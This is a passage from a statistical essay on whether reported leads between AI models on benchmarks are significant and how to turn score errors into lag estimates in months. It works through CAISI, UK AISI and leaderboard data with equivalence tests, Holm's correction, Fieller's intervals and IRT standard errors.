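Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build a confidence interval for a model's rank from paired tests against each rival, with Holm's correction for multiple testing. If a model in a group of ten is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than five, the interval for its rank runs from third to fifth. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time, even when some models were tied. Bootstrap intervals did well without ties but contained the true rank only 66% of the time with them.

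These intervals can be wide. A worked example in *csranks* (2024), which describes a software package for ranks, puts the United Kingdom anywhere from 7th to 23rd in an international test of school mathematics. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) found that rankings became less informative when they moved from large US commuting zones to counties and smaller areas. A leaderboard that lists every version and reasoning setting of each model is likely to have the same problem.

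### Showing that two models are equal

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two models are equally good. If A alone gets 40 questions right and B alone gets 30 right, A could be five points ahead or B one point ahead. This matters for lag estimates because a tester may conclude that a follower has caught up once the leader no longer scores significantly higher. That happens sooner on a noisier test, which makes the lag look shorter.

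An equivalence test assumes that two models differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use this kind of test to decide whether a generic medicine acts like the original. Before seeing the results, the tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, then check whether model A's lead and model B's lead are both below the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

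The table applies a margin of three points to the 500 questions.

| Only A solves | Only B solves | A's lead | 90% interval | Significant lead? | Equal within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 2.0 points | −0.7 to 4.7 | no | not shown |
| 15 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | yes | not shown |
| 35 | 35 | 0 | −2.8 to 2.8 | no | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.6 | yes | yes |

In the first row, the data are too weak to show either a lead or parity, which is a common result on small benchmarks. In the last row, A is better, but by too little to matter.

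The margin needs a justification, and the pace of the frontier is a natural choice when measuring a lag. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, the frontier rose by 2.5 points a month, so with a margin of 2.5 points, "level" means within a month of each other.

Showing that two models perform about equally well takes more data than most testers have. If two models near 80% are truly equal, a paired test needs about 3,400 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they are within two points of each other. With 500 questions, an average of 70 disagreements and a margin of three points, the test would succeed only about one time in eight, so the exact tie in the third row was lucky.

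### Significant leads and leads that matter

Some critics object that whether a lead is significant depends on the size of the test, and so partly on the tester's budget, neither of which affects how much the lead matters. With about 50,000 shared questions, a half-point lead would be significant 80% of the time, though hardly any user would notice it. On a 30-question test, a ten-point lead usually isn't significant, though it could matter a great deal.

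The same measured lead can be statistically significant in one test and not in another, so the usual response is to report the difference with its confidence interval. For example, two tests might both find a lead of two points, one with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 5.3 and the other with an interval from 0.3 to 3.7. The second test is more precise, but if a reader only cares about leads above three points, neither test settles the question. The interval also shows whether the lead is significant, which is roughly when the 95% interval excludes zero.

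Miller recommends a table that gives the difference between two models' scores on each test, with its standard error, 95% interval and correlation. An invented example compares two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests, HumanEval and the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, but the only statistically significant difference is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third, MATH. Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression that Dreadnought is better. That conclusion is too strong, because the intervals include Dreadnought leads of up to seven points on HumanEval and six on MGSM, while Galleon's lead on MATH is at most about four.

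## How many reported leads pass the test

The results table in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a leader and a follower on the same nine benchmarks and gives a standard error for almost every score. It covers the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The question-by-question results are not public, so a reader can run only the unpaired test, which divides the gap between two scores by the standard error of the gap. The gap is significant at the 5% level if the result, called z, is above 1.96.

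### GPT-5.5 against GLM-5.2

On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 ± 1.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 ± 2.0. The gap is 5.7 points and its standard error is $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 2.0^2} = 2.7$, so z is 2.1 and the p-value is 0.034. The table repeats this calculation for all nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | Lead | SE of lead | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 19.3 | 1.4 | 13.6 | below 0.0001 |
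| CTF-Archive | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 31.2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | below 0.0001 |
| PortBench | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 36.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 | below 0.0001 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.034 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| FrontierScience | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
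| SMT 2025 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Four of the nine leads are significant at the 5% level. After Holm's correction for nine comparisons, only the leads on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and PortBench remain significant. The fourth, on SWE-Bench Verified, would need a p-value below 0.0083 to pass. It also fails Benjamini and Hochberg's more lenient correction, where the limit is 0.022.

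The p-value for OTIS AIME is too low because the formula gives GPT-5.5's perfect score an error of zero. If each model gave 210 answers, GPT-5.5 got all of them right and GLM-5.2 got three wrong. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of 0.25, which is the probability that all three mistakes would come from the same model if the two were equally good. No model could have scored higher than GPT-5.5, so this benchmark cannot show that any model leads GLM-5.2.

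Six of the leads fail the test individually but are still evidence when taken together. GPT-5.5 is ahead on all nine benchmarks, and if the two models were equally good on each, one of them would lead on all nine only once in 256 times. The six weak leads can also be pooled by adding their z-values and dividing by $\sqrt 6$. The pooled z is 3.2, or 2.8 without the three mathematics tests, which is good evidence that GPT-5.5 is also ahead on software repair and science, though by much less than on the first three tests.

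CAISI ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. The leads on the two hacking benchmarks therefore apply to versions that the public cannot use.

### Wider errors, and paired ones

The unpaired test used above misses some real leads, while the printed error estimates, which seem to pool repeated attempts, make some leads look more certain than they are.

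Clustering matters most on ExploitBench. In the worst case, a model captures either every flag or none for each security flaw, so the benchmark has only 41 independent results. The standard errors are then 6.4 points for GLM-5.2, 7.7 for GPT-5.5 and 10.0 for the gap between them, and z falls from 13.6 to 1.9. The p-value is 0.053, so the lead narrowly fails the significance test at the 0.05 level.

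Real results should be far from this limit. If the share of flags captured had a standard deviation of 20 points across flaws, z would be 4.4, and with 30 points it would be 2.9. Both values would be significant after Holm's correction.

Among the other leads, the one on CTF-Archive would lose significance only if its errors were four times as large. Its reported errors match a single attempt per challenge, so repeated attempts can't have shrunk them. The PortBench lead would lose significance if its errors were 3.6 times as large, but outsiders can't check those errors because CAISI keeps the benchmark private and does not state how many tools it contains. The SWE-Bench Verified lead would lose significance if its errors were just 8% larger.

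If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, as the rule of thumb implies, the lead on SWE-Bench Verified has a z of 3.0 and remains significant after Holm's correction, bringing the number of significant leads to four. The lead on GPQA Diamond has a z of 2.3 and is significant only without the correction. The z for ExploitBench rises to 2.7 even in the worst case. A reasonable count for GPT-5.5 against GLM-5.2 is therefore three or four significant leads out of nine.

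### Two leaders, and two followers

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are both near the frontier, and by the same test they differ significantly on only two of nine benchmarks. Mythos Preview leads by 16.5 points on ExploitBench (z = 10.6) and by 8.6 points on SWE-Bench Verified (z = 3.8). On the other seven, the largest z is 1.3, for GPT-5.5's 4.9-point lead on CTF-Archive, and GPT-5.5 is nominally ahead on four. In the worst case for clustering, the z for ExploitBench falls to 1.5, which leaves one significant lead out of nine.

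The next table gives the same count for five pairs of models, using the printed errors throughout and applying Holm's correction separately to each pair. The last row has seven benchmarks because DeepSeek V4 Pro has no ExploitBench score and its CTF-Archive score is partly a statistical estimate with no printed error.

| Pair (leader first) | Benchmarks | Significant at 5% | After Holm's correction |
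|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 0 | 0 |

GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests don't separate any of the five pairs. All five models score above 90% on them, so there is little room for a lead.

The last row is relevant to CAISI's judgement that probably no open-weight model was stronger than GLM-5.2 at its release. GLM-5.2 scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on five of the seven benchmarks, but the largest z is 1.3 and pooling all seven gives only 1.0. These scores suggest that the two models were close. The case for GLM-5.2 depends more on its hacking results and on the combined ability score.

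The six-month lag is based on a different comparison, between GLM-5.2 and the older GPT-5.2. The table has no scores for GPT-5.2, so readers cannot use it to test how closely the two models match.

### Neighbours in a ranking

Public rankings provide more leads to count. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks from ten invented companies. An AI grader marked each answer against about 14 criteria, and a model's score is the share it met, averaged over three attempts per task. They then compared every pair of models task by task and corrected the 36 p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg method.

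After the correction, 34 of the 36 gaps are significant. The two that are not are between neighbours in the ranking. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is 1.2 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval −2.9 to 5.1), and GLM-5.2 is 1.9 points ahead of xAI's Grok 4.5 (−1.6 to 5.4).

The total of 34 is misleadingly high, because most of the 36 pairs are far apart. All 28 pairs at least two ranks apart pass, at a corrected level of 1%. Of the eight neighbouring pairs, six pass, three of them narrowly, with leads of 3.7 or 3.8 points. Those three include the lead of the top model, Claude Fable 5, over Muse Spark 1.1. The uncorrected p-values for these three leads must be between about 0.009 and 0.047, so they would very probably fail Holm's stricter correction.

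The three narrow passes also depend on treating the 160 tasks as independent. Each group of 16 tasks uses one company's files, so a model that misreads that company's accounts could lose points on several of them. A correlation of only 0.05 between the score differences within a company would widen the margins of error by about a third, which is roughly enough to make all three leads fail the test.

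The top lead disappears if the same runs are scored by whether a model solved each task perfectly at least once in eight attempts. By that measure, Claude Fable 5 beat Muse Spark 1.1 on 16 tasks and lost to it on 18. Claude Fable 5 leads on the main score because it wins by larger margins. With a limit of $1 per task, Muse Spark 1.1 led by 47.2% to 11.8%.

GLM-5.2's row is the useful one for estimating lag. The model is in fifth place, and the four models above it have statistically significant leads of 5.0 to 13.7 points. It narrowly led Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points and moved ahead when Benchek and colleagues switched to different agent software.

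The gap between two models' scores has a standard error of about two points, which is small for 160 tasks. If tasks were marked only right or wrong, the standard error would be about four points for scores near 50%, even with the models compared task by task. It is lower here because the tasks give partial credit and each model attempts them more than once. The scores are also well spread out, with an average of four points between one model and the next.

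### Crowded leaderboards

Leads between neighbouring entries pass the test much less often when a ranking has many entries. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) audited 14 public rankings, including one for SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, each a combination of a model and agent software. Two entries, both built on Claude Opus 4.5, are tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random and re-ranked all the entries each time. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry, which uses ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code, came first in 26.4%.

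They then grouped entries into tiers, taking the middle 80% of each entry's ranks as its interval and placing entries in the same tier if their intervals have at least one rank in common. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries, or 24 if the intervals cover 95% of the draws. Drawing 268 tasks instead of the full 500 makes the ranks about 1.4 times as noisy, which exaggerates the size of the tiers. Using 80% intervals has the opposite effect, so 13 is a reasonable rough count.

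The top tier has more than one member in 12 of the 14 rankings. The first exception is a customer-service test for a telephone company, where one of seven models solved 98% of 114 tasks and no other model scored close enough to share its tier. A score near 100% can therefore still show a lead over weaker models, but not over others that are also near the top. The second exception is LiveBench, where 81 models answered 318 questions in three subjects. One model is alone in the top tier when the questions are pooled, but the top tiers for the separate subjects have 2, 4 and 19 members.

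The winner's curse inflates the leaders' 79.2% by an estimated 0.9 points. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. The inflation was probably smaller for the earlier records, because the 0.9 estimate comes from the February 2026 ranking, which had more entries. But a paired test on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points at this level, so a rise of 0.8 points is less than half a standard error.

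*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports the lowest pass rate. It tested 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average on six benchmarks. Only three passed a one-sided test with no correction for the number of comparisons. The median z was 0.17, and 95% of the gaps had a z below 0.78.

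The leaderboard's six benchmarks have 28,659 questions in total, but this reduces the error less than one would expect because the ranking gives each benchmark equal weight, so the smallest ones contribute most of the error. When Yang and Chen scored five related models on two of the six, GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, caused 91% of the variance in the combined score, and MMLU, with 14,042 questions, caused 9%. Any index that averages benchmarks with equal weights has this problem.

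A published table can't show whether a developer tested many variants of a model in private and released only the best. According to Yang and Chen, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison site before one release. A lead has to be larger to count as evidence if the developer chose the best of 27 variants. The simplest safe correction divides the 5% significance level by 27, which raises the required z from 1.64 to 2.9 in a one-sided test. A smaller z can be enough because variants of one model make similar mistakes, so choosing the best of them inflates the score less than choosing the best of 27 unrelated models.

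How much smaller depends on the correlation between the variants' scores, which only the developer knows. The lead of the leaderboard's top model has a z of 2.61. With correlations like those Yang and Chen measured in public model families, this lead still counts as evidence if the developer tried no more than 13 to 17 variants, but not if it tried 27. In the comparison of GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2, the three large leads pass a threshold of 2.9, and the lead on SWE-Bench Verified fails.

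### Few problems, little power

A lead can also fail the test because the benchmark is too small. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models by the efficiency of the programs they write, including running time and peak memory. The models worked in seven programming languages on two sets of tasks, one with 99 problems from the practice site LeetCode and the other with ten demanding programs. For each problem that two models both solved, the faster program won. Rua and colleagues estimated each model's strength from these wins, measured the error by resampling whole problems, and applied Holm's correction to the 78 pairs of models.

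On the 99 problems, 42 of the 78 pairs differ significantly in running time. On the ten programs, only 21 pairs do, even though the models are further apart. The slowest model's programs take 3.6 times as long as those of the leader, GPT-6 Astra, compared with 1.6 times on the 99 problems. Testing in seven languages doesn't make up for having only ten programs, because results for the same program in different languages are related.

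A non-significant result can hide a large difference between models. GPT-5.4 mini counts as tied for first place, even though it wins an estimated 31% of comparisons on the ten programs, against 72% for GPT-6 Astra, and its programs take at least 2.6 times as long to run. It solved only 24 of the 70 combinations of program and language, so the test has too little data to tell the two models apart. For peak memory on the larger set, the tests find no significant difference within any of the 78 pairs of models. This is more convincing as a tie, because every model wins 49% to 51% of its comparisons.

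Lag estimates usually measure capabilities other than speed and memory use, but the same statistical lesson applies to a mathematics benchmark with only 30 or 41 problems.

### How far these audits generalise

In all of these audits, whether a lead passes depends mostly on the size of the gap relative to its error. A lead over a model several months behind usually passes on tests where neither model scores near 100%. No lead passes on tests where both models score near 100%. Three of the nine leads over GLM-5.2 are so large that no plausible correction removes them. Leads between neighboring models in a ranking often pass when the ranking has nine models, four points apart on average, and almost never pass when it has hundreds.

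The pass rate for reported leads is 94% for all pairs in the accounting benchmark, 75% for adjacent pairs in the same ranking and under 1% on the Open LLM Leaderboard. These rates differ more because of which pairs each audit included than because of how carefully the leads were reported, so a single overall rate would mean little.

Nobody seems to have systematically checked the leads that developers claim when they launch models, and these audits are no substitute. CAISI's table has five models chosen by one tester. The Open LLM Leaderboard consists of open models that are old by 2026 standards, and many entries on SWE-bench Verified differ only in their agent software. Leads claimed at launch may pass the test less often than those in any of these audits, since developers can choose the benchmarks, set-up and rivals. They may also pass more often where a new model is far ahead.

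Estimating a lag requires two kinds of comparison. Showing that a follower is behind today's leader is easier, because the models' scores are far apart. Finding the past leader that the follower has matched means comparing models with nearly equal scores, and in these audits such comparisons fail most often.

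## Turning an error in the score into an error in months

A tester can estimate a lag without finding a past leader that scored the same as the follower. The usual shortcut divides the gap between today's scores by the pace of the frontier:

$$L = \frac{G}{r},$$

where $G$ is the gap in points and $r$ is the frontier's gain in points per month. A follower 100 points behind a frontier that gains 50 points a month has a lag of two months. This is the backward-looking lag, provided the frontier rose at about that pace between the follower's level and its own present level.

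Both $G$ and $r$ are estimates. Suppose the gap is 100 points with a standard error of 30, and the monthly gain is 50 with a standard error of 10. An error of 30 points in the gap moves the lag by $30/50 = 0.6$ months. An error of 10 points in the monthly gain is a fifth of that gain, so it moves the lag by about a fifth of two months, or 0.4 months. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up:

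$$\text{SE}_L \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}_G}{r}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L\,\text{SE}_r}{r}\right)^2} = \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.72.$$

Two standard errors either side of the two-month estimate give a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.4 months. Statisticians call this approximation the delta method or the Taylor method.

An error in the gap shifts the estimated lag by the same number of months however long the lag is, but the effect of an error in the pace grows with the lag. At 50 points a month, a follower 500 points behind lags by ten months. The 30-point error in the gap still makes that estimate uncertain by only 0.6 months, while the error in the pace makes it uncertain by two. When the lag is long, measuring the follower more precisely therefore helps little if the pace of the frontier is uncertain.

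### Fieller's method

The delta method gives a symmetric interval, but the true uncertainty is lopsided. If the gap is 100 points and the frontier gains 50 points a month, the lag is 2 months. If the frontier gains 70 points a month instead, the lag is 1.4 months, 0.6 shorter. If it gains only 30, the lag is 3.3 months, 1.3 longer.

Edgar Fieller published an interval for ratios in 1940 that allows for this. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains it for researchers in psychology, few of whom used it. Like the Wilson interval for a test score, it goes through the possible values and keeps those that the data do not contradict. If the true lag is $L$, then the true gap equals $L$ times the true monthly gain, so the measured value of $G - Lr$ should be within chance error of zero. The interval contains every $L$ for which

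$$(G - Lr)^2 \le z^2\left(\text{SE}_G^2 + L^2\,\text{SE}_r^2\right), \qquad z = 1.96.$$

A lag of 3.5 months is just outside the delta interval. It implies a gap of 175 points, 75 more than the tester measured. The standard error of this difference is $\sqrt{30^2 + 35^2} = 46$, so the difference is 1.6 standard errors and Fieller's interval includes 3.5 months. A lag of 0.7 months is inside the delta interval, but it implies a gap of 35 points, 65 fewer than measured. The standard error here is 31, so the difference is 2.1 standard errors and Fieller's interval excludes 0.7 months. Solving the quadratic gives limits of 0.8 and 3.9 months.

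The errors in $G$ and $r$ are often related, because the tester also uses the leader's latest score to calculate the pace. If that score is too high, both the gap and the pace come out too large, and part of the error cancels. Franz's version of the formula has a covariance term for this. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, Fieller's interval in the example shrinks to between 1.0 and 3.2 months.

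### Slow or uncertain progress

The table keeps the gap at 100 ± 30 points and changes only the frontier's monthly gain. The ± signs are standard errors.

| Monthly gain | Lag | Delta method, 95% | Fieller's method, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ± 5 | 2 months | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| 50 ± 10 | 2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.8 to 3.9 |
| 50 ± 20 | 2 | 0.0 to 4.0 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| 50 ± 25 | 2 | −0.3 to 4.3 | 0.7 to 100 |
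| 50 ± 30 | 2 | −0.6 to 4.6 | no upper limit |
| 10 ± 2 | 10 | 2.9 to 17.1 | 3.9 to 19.7 |

When the frontier gains only 10 points a month, each point of error in the score produces five times as many months of error in the lag as when it gains 50. The interval in the last row is therefore five times as wide as the one for 50 ± 10, although the tester measured the gap equally precisely. If the frontier stopped improving, a follower one point behind could have a lag of years.

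Uncertainty about the frontier's pace harms an estimate of the lag more than a slow pace does. A gain of 50 ± 30 is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so we cannot rule out that the frontier stood still, which would make the lag infinite. Fieller's method gives a bounded interval only if the gain differs significantly from zero. If the gap were also poorly measured, at 30 ± 30 points, the method would not exclude any value of the lag.

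Researchers tend to distrust intervals without finite limits, and *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) gives this as the probable reason many use other methods. But any method that always returns finite limits, including the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap, can fall short of its stated confidence level by any amount. Franz points out that publishing a lag only when Fieller's limits are finite causes the same problem, because the published intervals are then a selected group with lower coverage.

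The delta method is often accurate enough. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) simulated 10,000 data sets for each of several distributions and sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. Fieller's method was more accurate for some of the small samples, but the simpler methods did comparably well, and the paper recommends the delta method with a small correction for bias. In the table, the delta method and Fieller's method agree to about a tenth of a month when the standard error of the gain is a tenth of the gain. A trend over a year or more may be that precise, but a pace estimated from the last two or three releases seldom is.

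### The eight months of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It fitted a one-parameter IRT model, in which questions differ only in difficulty, to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A two-parameter model also estimates how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, but CAISI chose the simpler version because it predicted results well. The fit gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area.

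The table below gives the resulting scores with their 95% intervals. The last column shows how often each model would solve a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, calculated from the scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

| Model | Score | Points above DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chance on such a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 460 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 199 | 76% |
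| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −51 | 43% |

CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. Converting the ± 28 points to months requires the rate at which the frontier score rose. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the frontier rose 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is 54 points a month over eight and a half months, 58 over eight, or 51 over nine. At 54 points a month, ± 28 points is about ± 0.5 months.

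This calculation is useful only for converting the error in the score into months. It cannot confirm the eight-month estimate, because the pace of 54 points a month assumes that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5. Dividing the 460-point gap by that pace therefore gives back the time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Even the half-month figure assumes a steady pace. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about six months after GPT-5, and scored roughly 200 points higher, which is 33 points a month. The next 261 points took less than three months. The error in the date the frontier passed 800 depends on the pace around that level. At 33 points a month, ± 28 points is ± 0.8 months.

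### What the half month leaves out

The ± 28 describes the error in one model's score. Several other errors affect the lag, and some are larger.

- **GPT-5's score.** If it has a similar interval, the difference between the two models has an error of $\sqrt{28^2 + 28^2} = 40$ points, or 0.7 months.
- **The pace of the frontier.** When the tester divides a gap by a pace, an error of 10% in the pace moves an eight-month lag by 0.8 months. Together with the 0.7 months, this would make the interval about ± 1.1 months.
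- **The benchmarks.** On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which CAISI describes as about two months old at the time. The choice of tests therefore accounts for a difference of six months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to produce a long lag, but another reasonable set could still give a different answer.
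- **The set-up.** A token budget that is the same for all models can still hold back one more than another.
- **A missing result.** CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's CTF-Archive score from only part of the test.
- **The idea of a single ability.** DeepSeek V4 Pro outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, by one to five points. It was 14 points behind on CTF-Archive and 16 behind on PortBench. The one-parameter model has no place for such a profile, since it gives the model with the higher ability a better chance on every question. The mathematics tests are small, so chance could explain part of the pattern there.

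The ± 28 also leaves out the rule for "caught up" and the release dates.

### How far to trust an IRT error

CAISI does not state how it calculated the ± 28. The standard formula for a one-parameter model is

$$\text{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}},$$

where $p_j$ is the model's chance of solving question $j$. A question that the model has an even chance of solving adds 0.25 to the sum, and one that it solves 97% of the time adds only 0.03. By this formula, an interval of ± 28 points corresponds to about 590 questions of exactly the right difficulty. Mathematics tests on which the models score 96% add very little information. The formula also explains why Kimi K3 later received a wider interval, since UK AISI / CAISI had to base its score on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone.

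The formula treats the difficulty of every question as known, although the tester estimates it from the same data. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), a study of 889 data sets from human testing, warns that ignoring this second source of error makes IRT scores look more reliable than they are. With 35 AI models, this error is large. Even if each model had an even chance of solving a question, the standard error of that question's difficulty would be 59 points. If all the models solve a question, or none does, the data put no limit on how easy or hard it could be.

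These errors partly average out over hundreds of questions. A question that the tester wrongly rates as hard also raises the estimated ability of every model that attempted it. This effect cancels in the gap between two models that took the same tests, but not when one of them skipped a benchmark. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding questions made the estimates of the models' abilities more accurate but did little for the estimates of the questions' parameters, and adding models did the reverse. A benchmark suite with over a thousand questions and 35 models should therefore give more accurate estimates of the models' abilities than of the questions' parameters.

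The statistical model's assumptions are a separate worry. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard software was built for human exams, where many people answer a modest number of questions and their abilities follow a bell curve. AI benchmarks have few test-takers and far more questions, and abilities may be clustered. Jiang and colleagues took question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods, across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few AI models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

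CAISI's 35 models are a small sample by the standards of human testing, and abilities in a set concentrated on leading models from a few developers are unlikely to follow a bell curve. The warning is therefore relevant, but it does not show that CAISI's scores are wrong. CAISI has not named its estimation method, and a one-parameter model has far fewer parameters to estimate than more flexible models do. A one-parameter model also avoids a problem that *Position* (2025) raises about models with a discrimination parameter, which can assign different abilities to two AI models with the same accuracy because they missed different questions. In a one-parameter model, two AI models that answer the same equally weighted questions and get the same number right have the same ability.

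A lag depends on the distances between scores, while a ranking depends only on their order. If the estimation method stretched the whole scale by a fifth, the gap and the monthly gain would both grow by a fifth and the lag would not change. If it stretched only the top of the scale, where few models have been tested and few questions are hard enough, the ranking would still be correct but the lag in months would be wrong.

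### The band around a trend line

A trend line spreads the error over more models than a comparison with one past leader. The 95% band that CAISI drew around its line in the GLM-5.2 assessment is a Working–Hotelling band, named after the two statisticians who introduced it in 1929. For a line fitted to $n$ models, the band at date $t$ extends either side of the line by

$$W s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}, \qquad W = \sqrt{2F_{0.95}(2,\,n-2)}.$$

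Here $s$ is the typical scatter of the models around the line, $\bar t$ is their average release date and $F$ is a value from a standard statistical table. If the true trend is straight and the usual assumptions hold, 95% of such bands contain the trend at every date, so a reader may reject any straight line that leaves the band anywhere. An ordinary interval covers the line only at one date chosen in advance, so it is narrower. With ten models, its multiplier is 2.3, compared with 3.0 for the band.

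To get a lag, the reader draws a horizontal line at the follower's score and notes the dates at which it enters and leaves the band. The date at which a fitted line reaches a given value is again a ratio, as Franz notes, because it depends on a difference in height divided by the slope. If the ordinary interval replaces the Working–Hotelling band, the two dates are exactly the limits Fieller's method gives for the crossing date.

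Suppose ten frontier models came out at even intervals over 16 months, the line fitted to their scores rises 54 points a month, and the scores scatter around it by 40 points. The confidence band around the line extends 38 points (0.7 months) either way in the middle of the period and 70 points (1.3 months) at the end. A follower that matches the frontier of eight months ago is near the middle, and combining the 38 points with its own error of ± 28 points gives about ± 0.9 months. The date for a follower only a month behind is less certain, because its score crosses the line near the end.

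CAISI fits its line only to record-setting models. Ordinary regression assumes that the points were not selected for high scores and that their errors are independent, and a set of records violates both assumptions. Because of the winner's curse, the set contains too many lucky scores. Each record also has to exceed the one before it, so the error in one score affects which later models are included. Because weak results are left out, the records probably scatter less around the line than the full set of strong models would, which makes $s$ too small and the band too narrow.

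Measurement error is a minor part of this problem on CAISI's scale. If two equally good models came out one after the other and each score had a standard error of 14 points, the later one would set a false record half the time. Those false records would average 16 points, or 0.3 months at 54 points a month. Real differences between models matter more. One developer may release a model far above the trend, and the line then depends on whether its rivals have had time to respond.

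The band also assumes that the trend is straight. CAISI starts its line at o1 because frontier models began to support reasoning then, but the pace may have changed again since.

### Leaving out one model at a time

Refitting a trend with each model left out in turn shows how much the trend depends on any single model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports this check for time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that it completes with a given chance of success. UK AISI sets that chance at 80% and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task.

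Time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so the pace is usually given as a doubling time $T$. The lag formula becomes

$$L = T \log_2\frac{H_L}{H_F},$$

where $H_L$ and $H_F$ are the horizons of the leader and the follower. The logarithm is the gap in doublings. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the frontier's cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Omitting any one model moved the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A follower two doublings behind would thus have a lag of 8.2 to 10 months, with 9.4 as the main estimate.

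The check shows that no single model was responsible for the trend, but it is little evidence that the trend will hold, and other results give reason for doubt. In November 2025 the institute had estimated eight months per doubling, which would make the same two doublings 16 months. After February, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, and UK AISI considers it unclear whether they mark a faster trend or an isolated jump. Deleting one old model cannot reproduce the effect of adding two new ones that both lie above the line.

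It also cannot reveal an error that all the points share. Only six tasks in the UK AISI suite would take a human eight hours or more, and the institute has few measured human times for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite cannot be used to determine how long a task must be before the model starts to fail. As a result, the intervals for the newest models have very high upper limits.

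### METR's intervals in months

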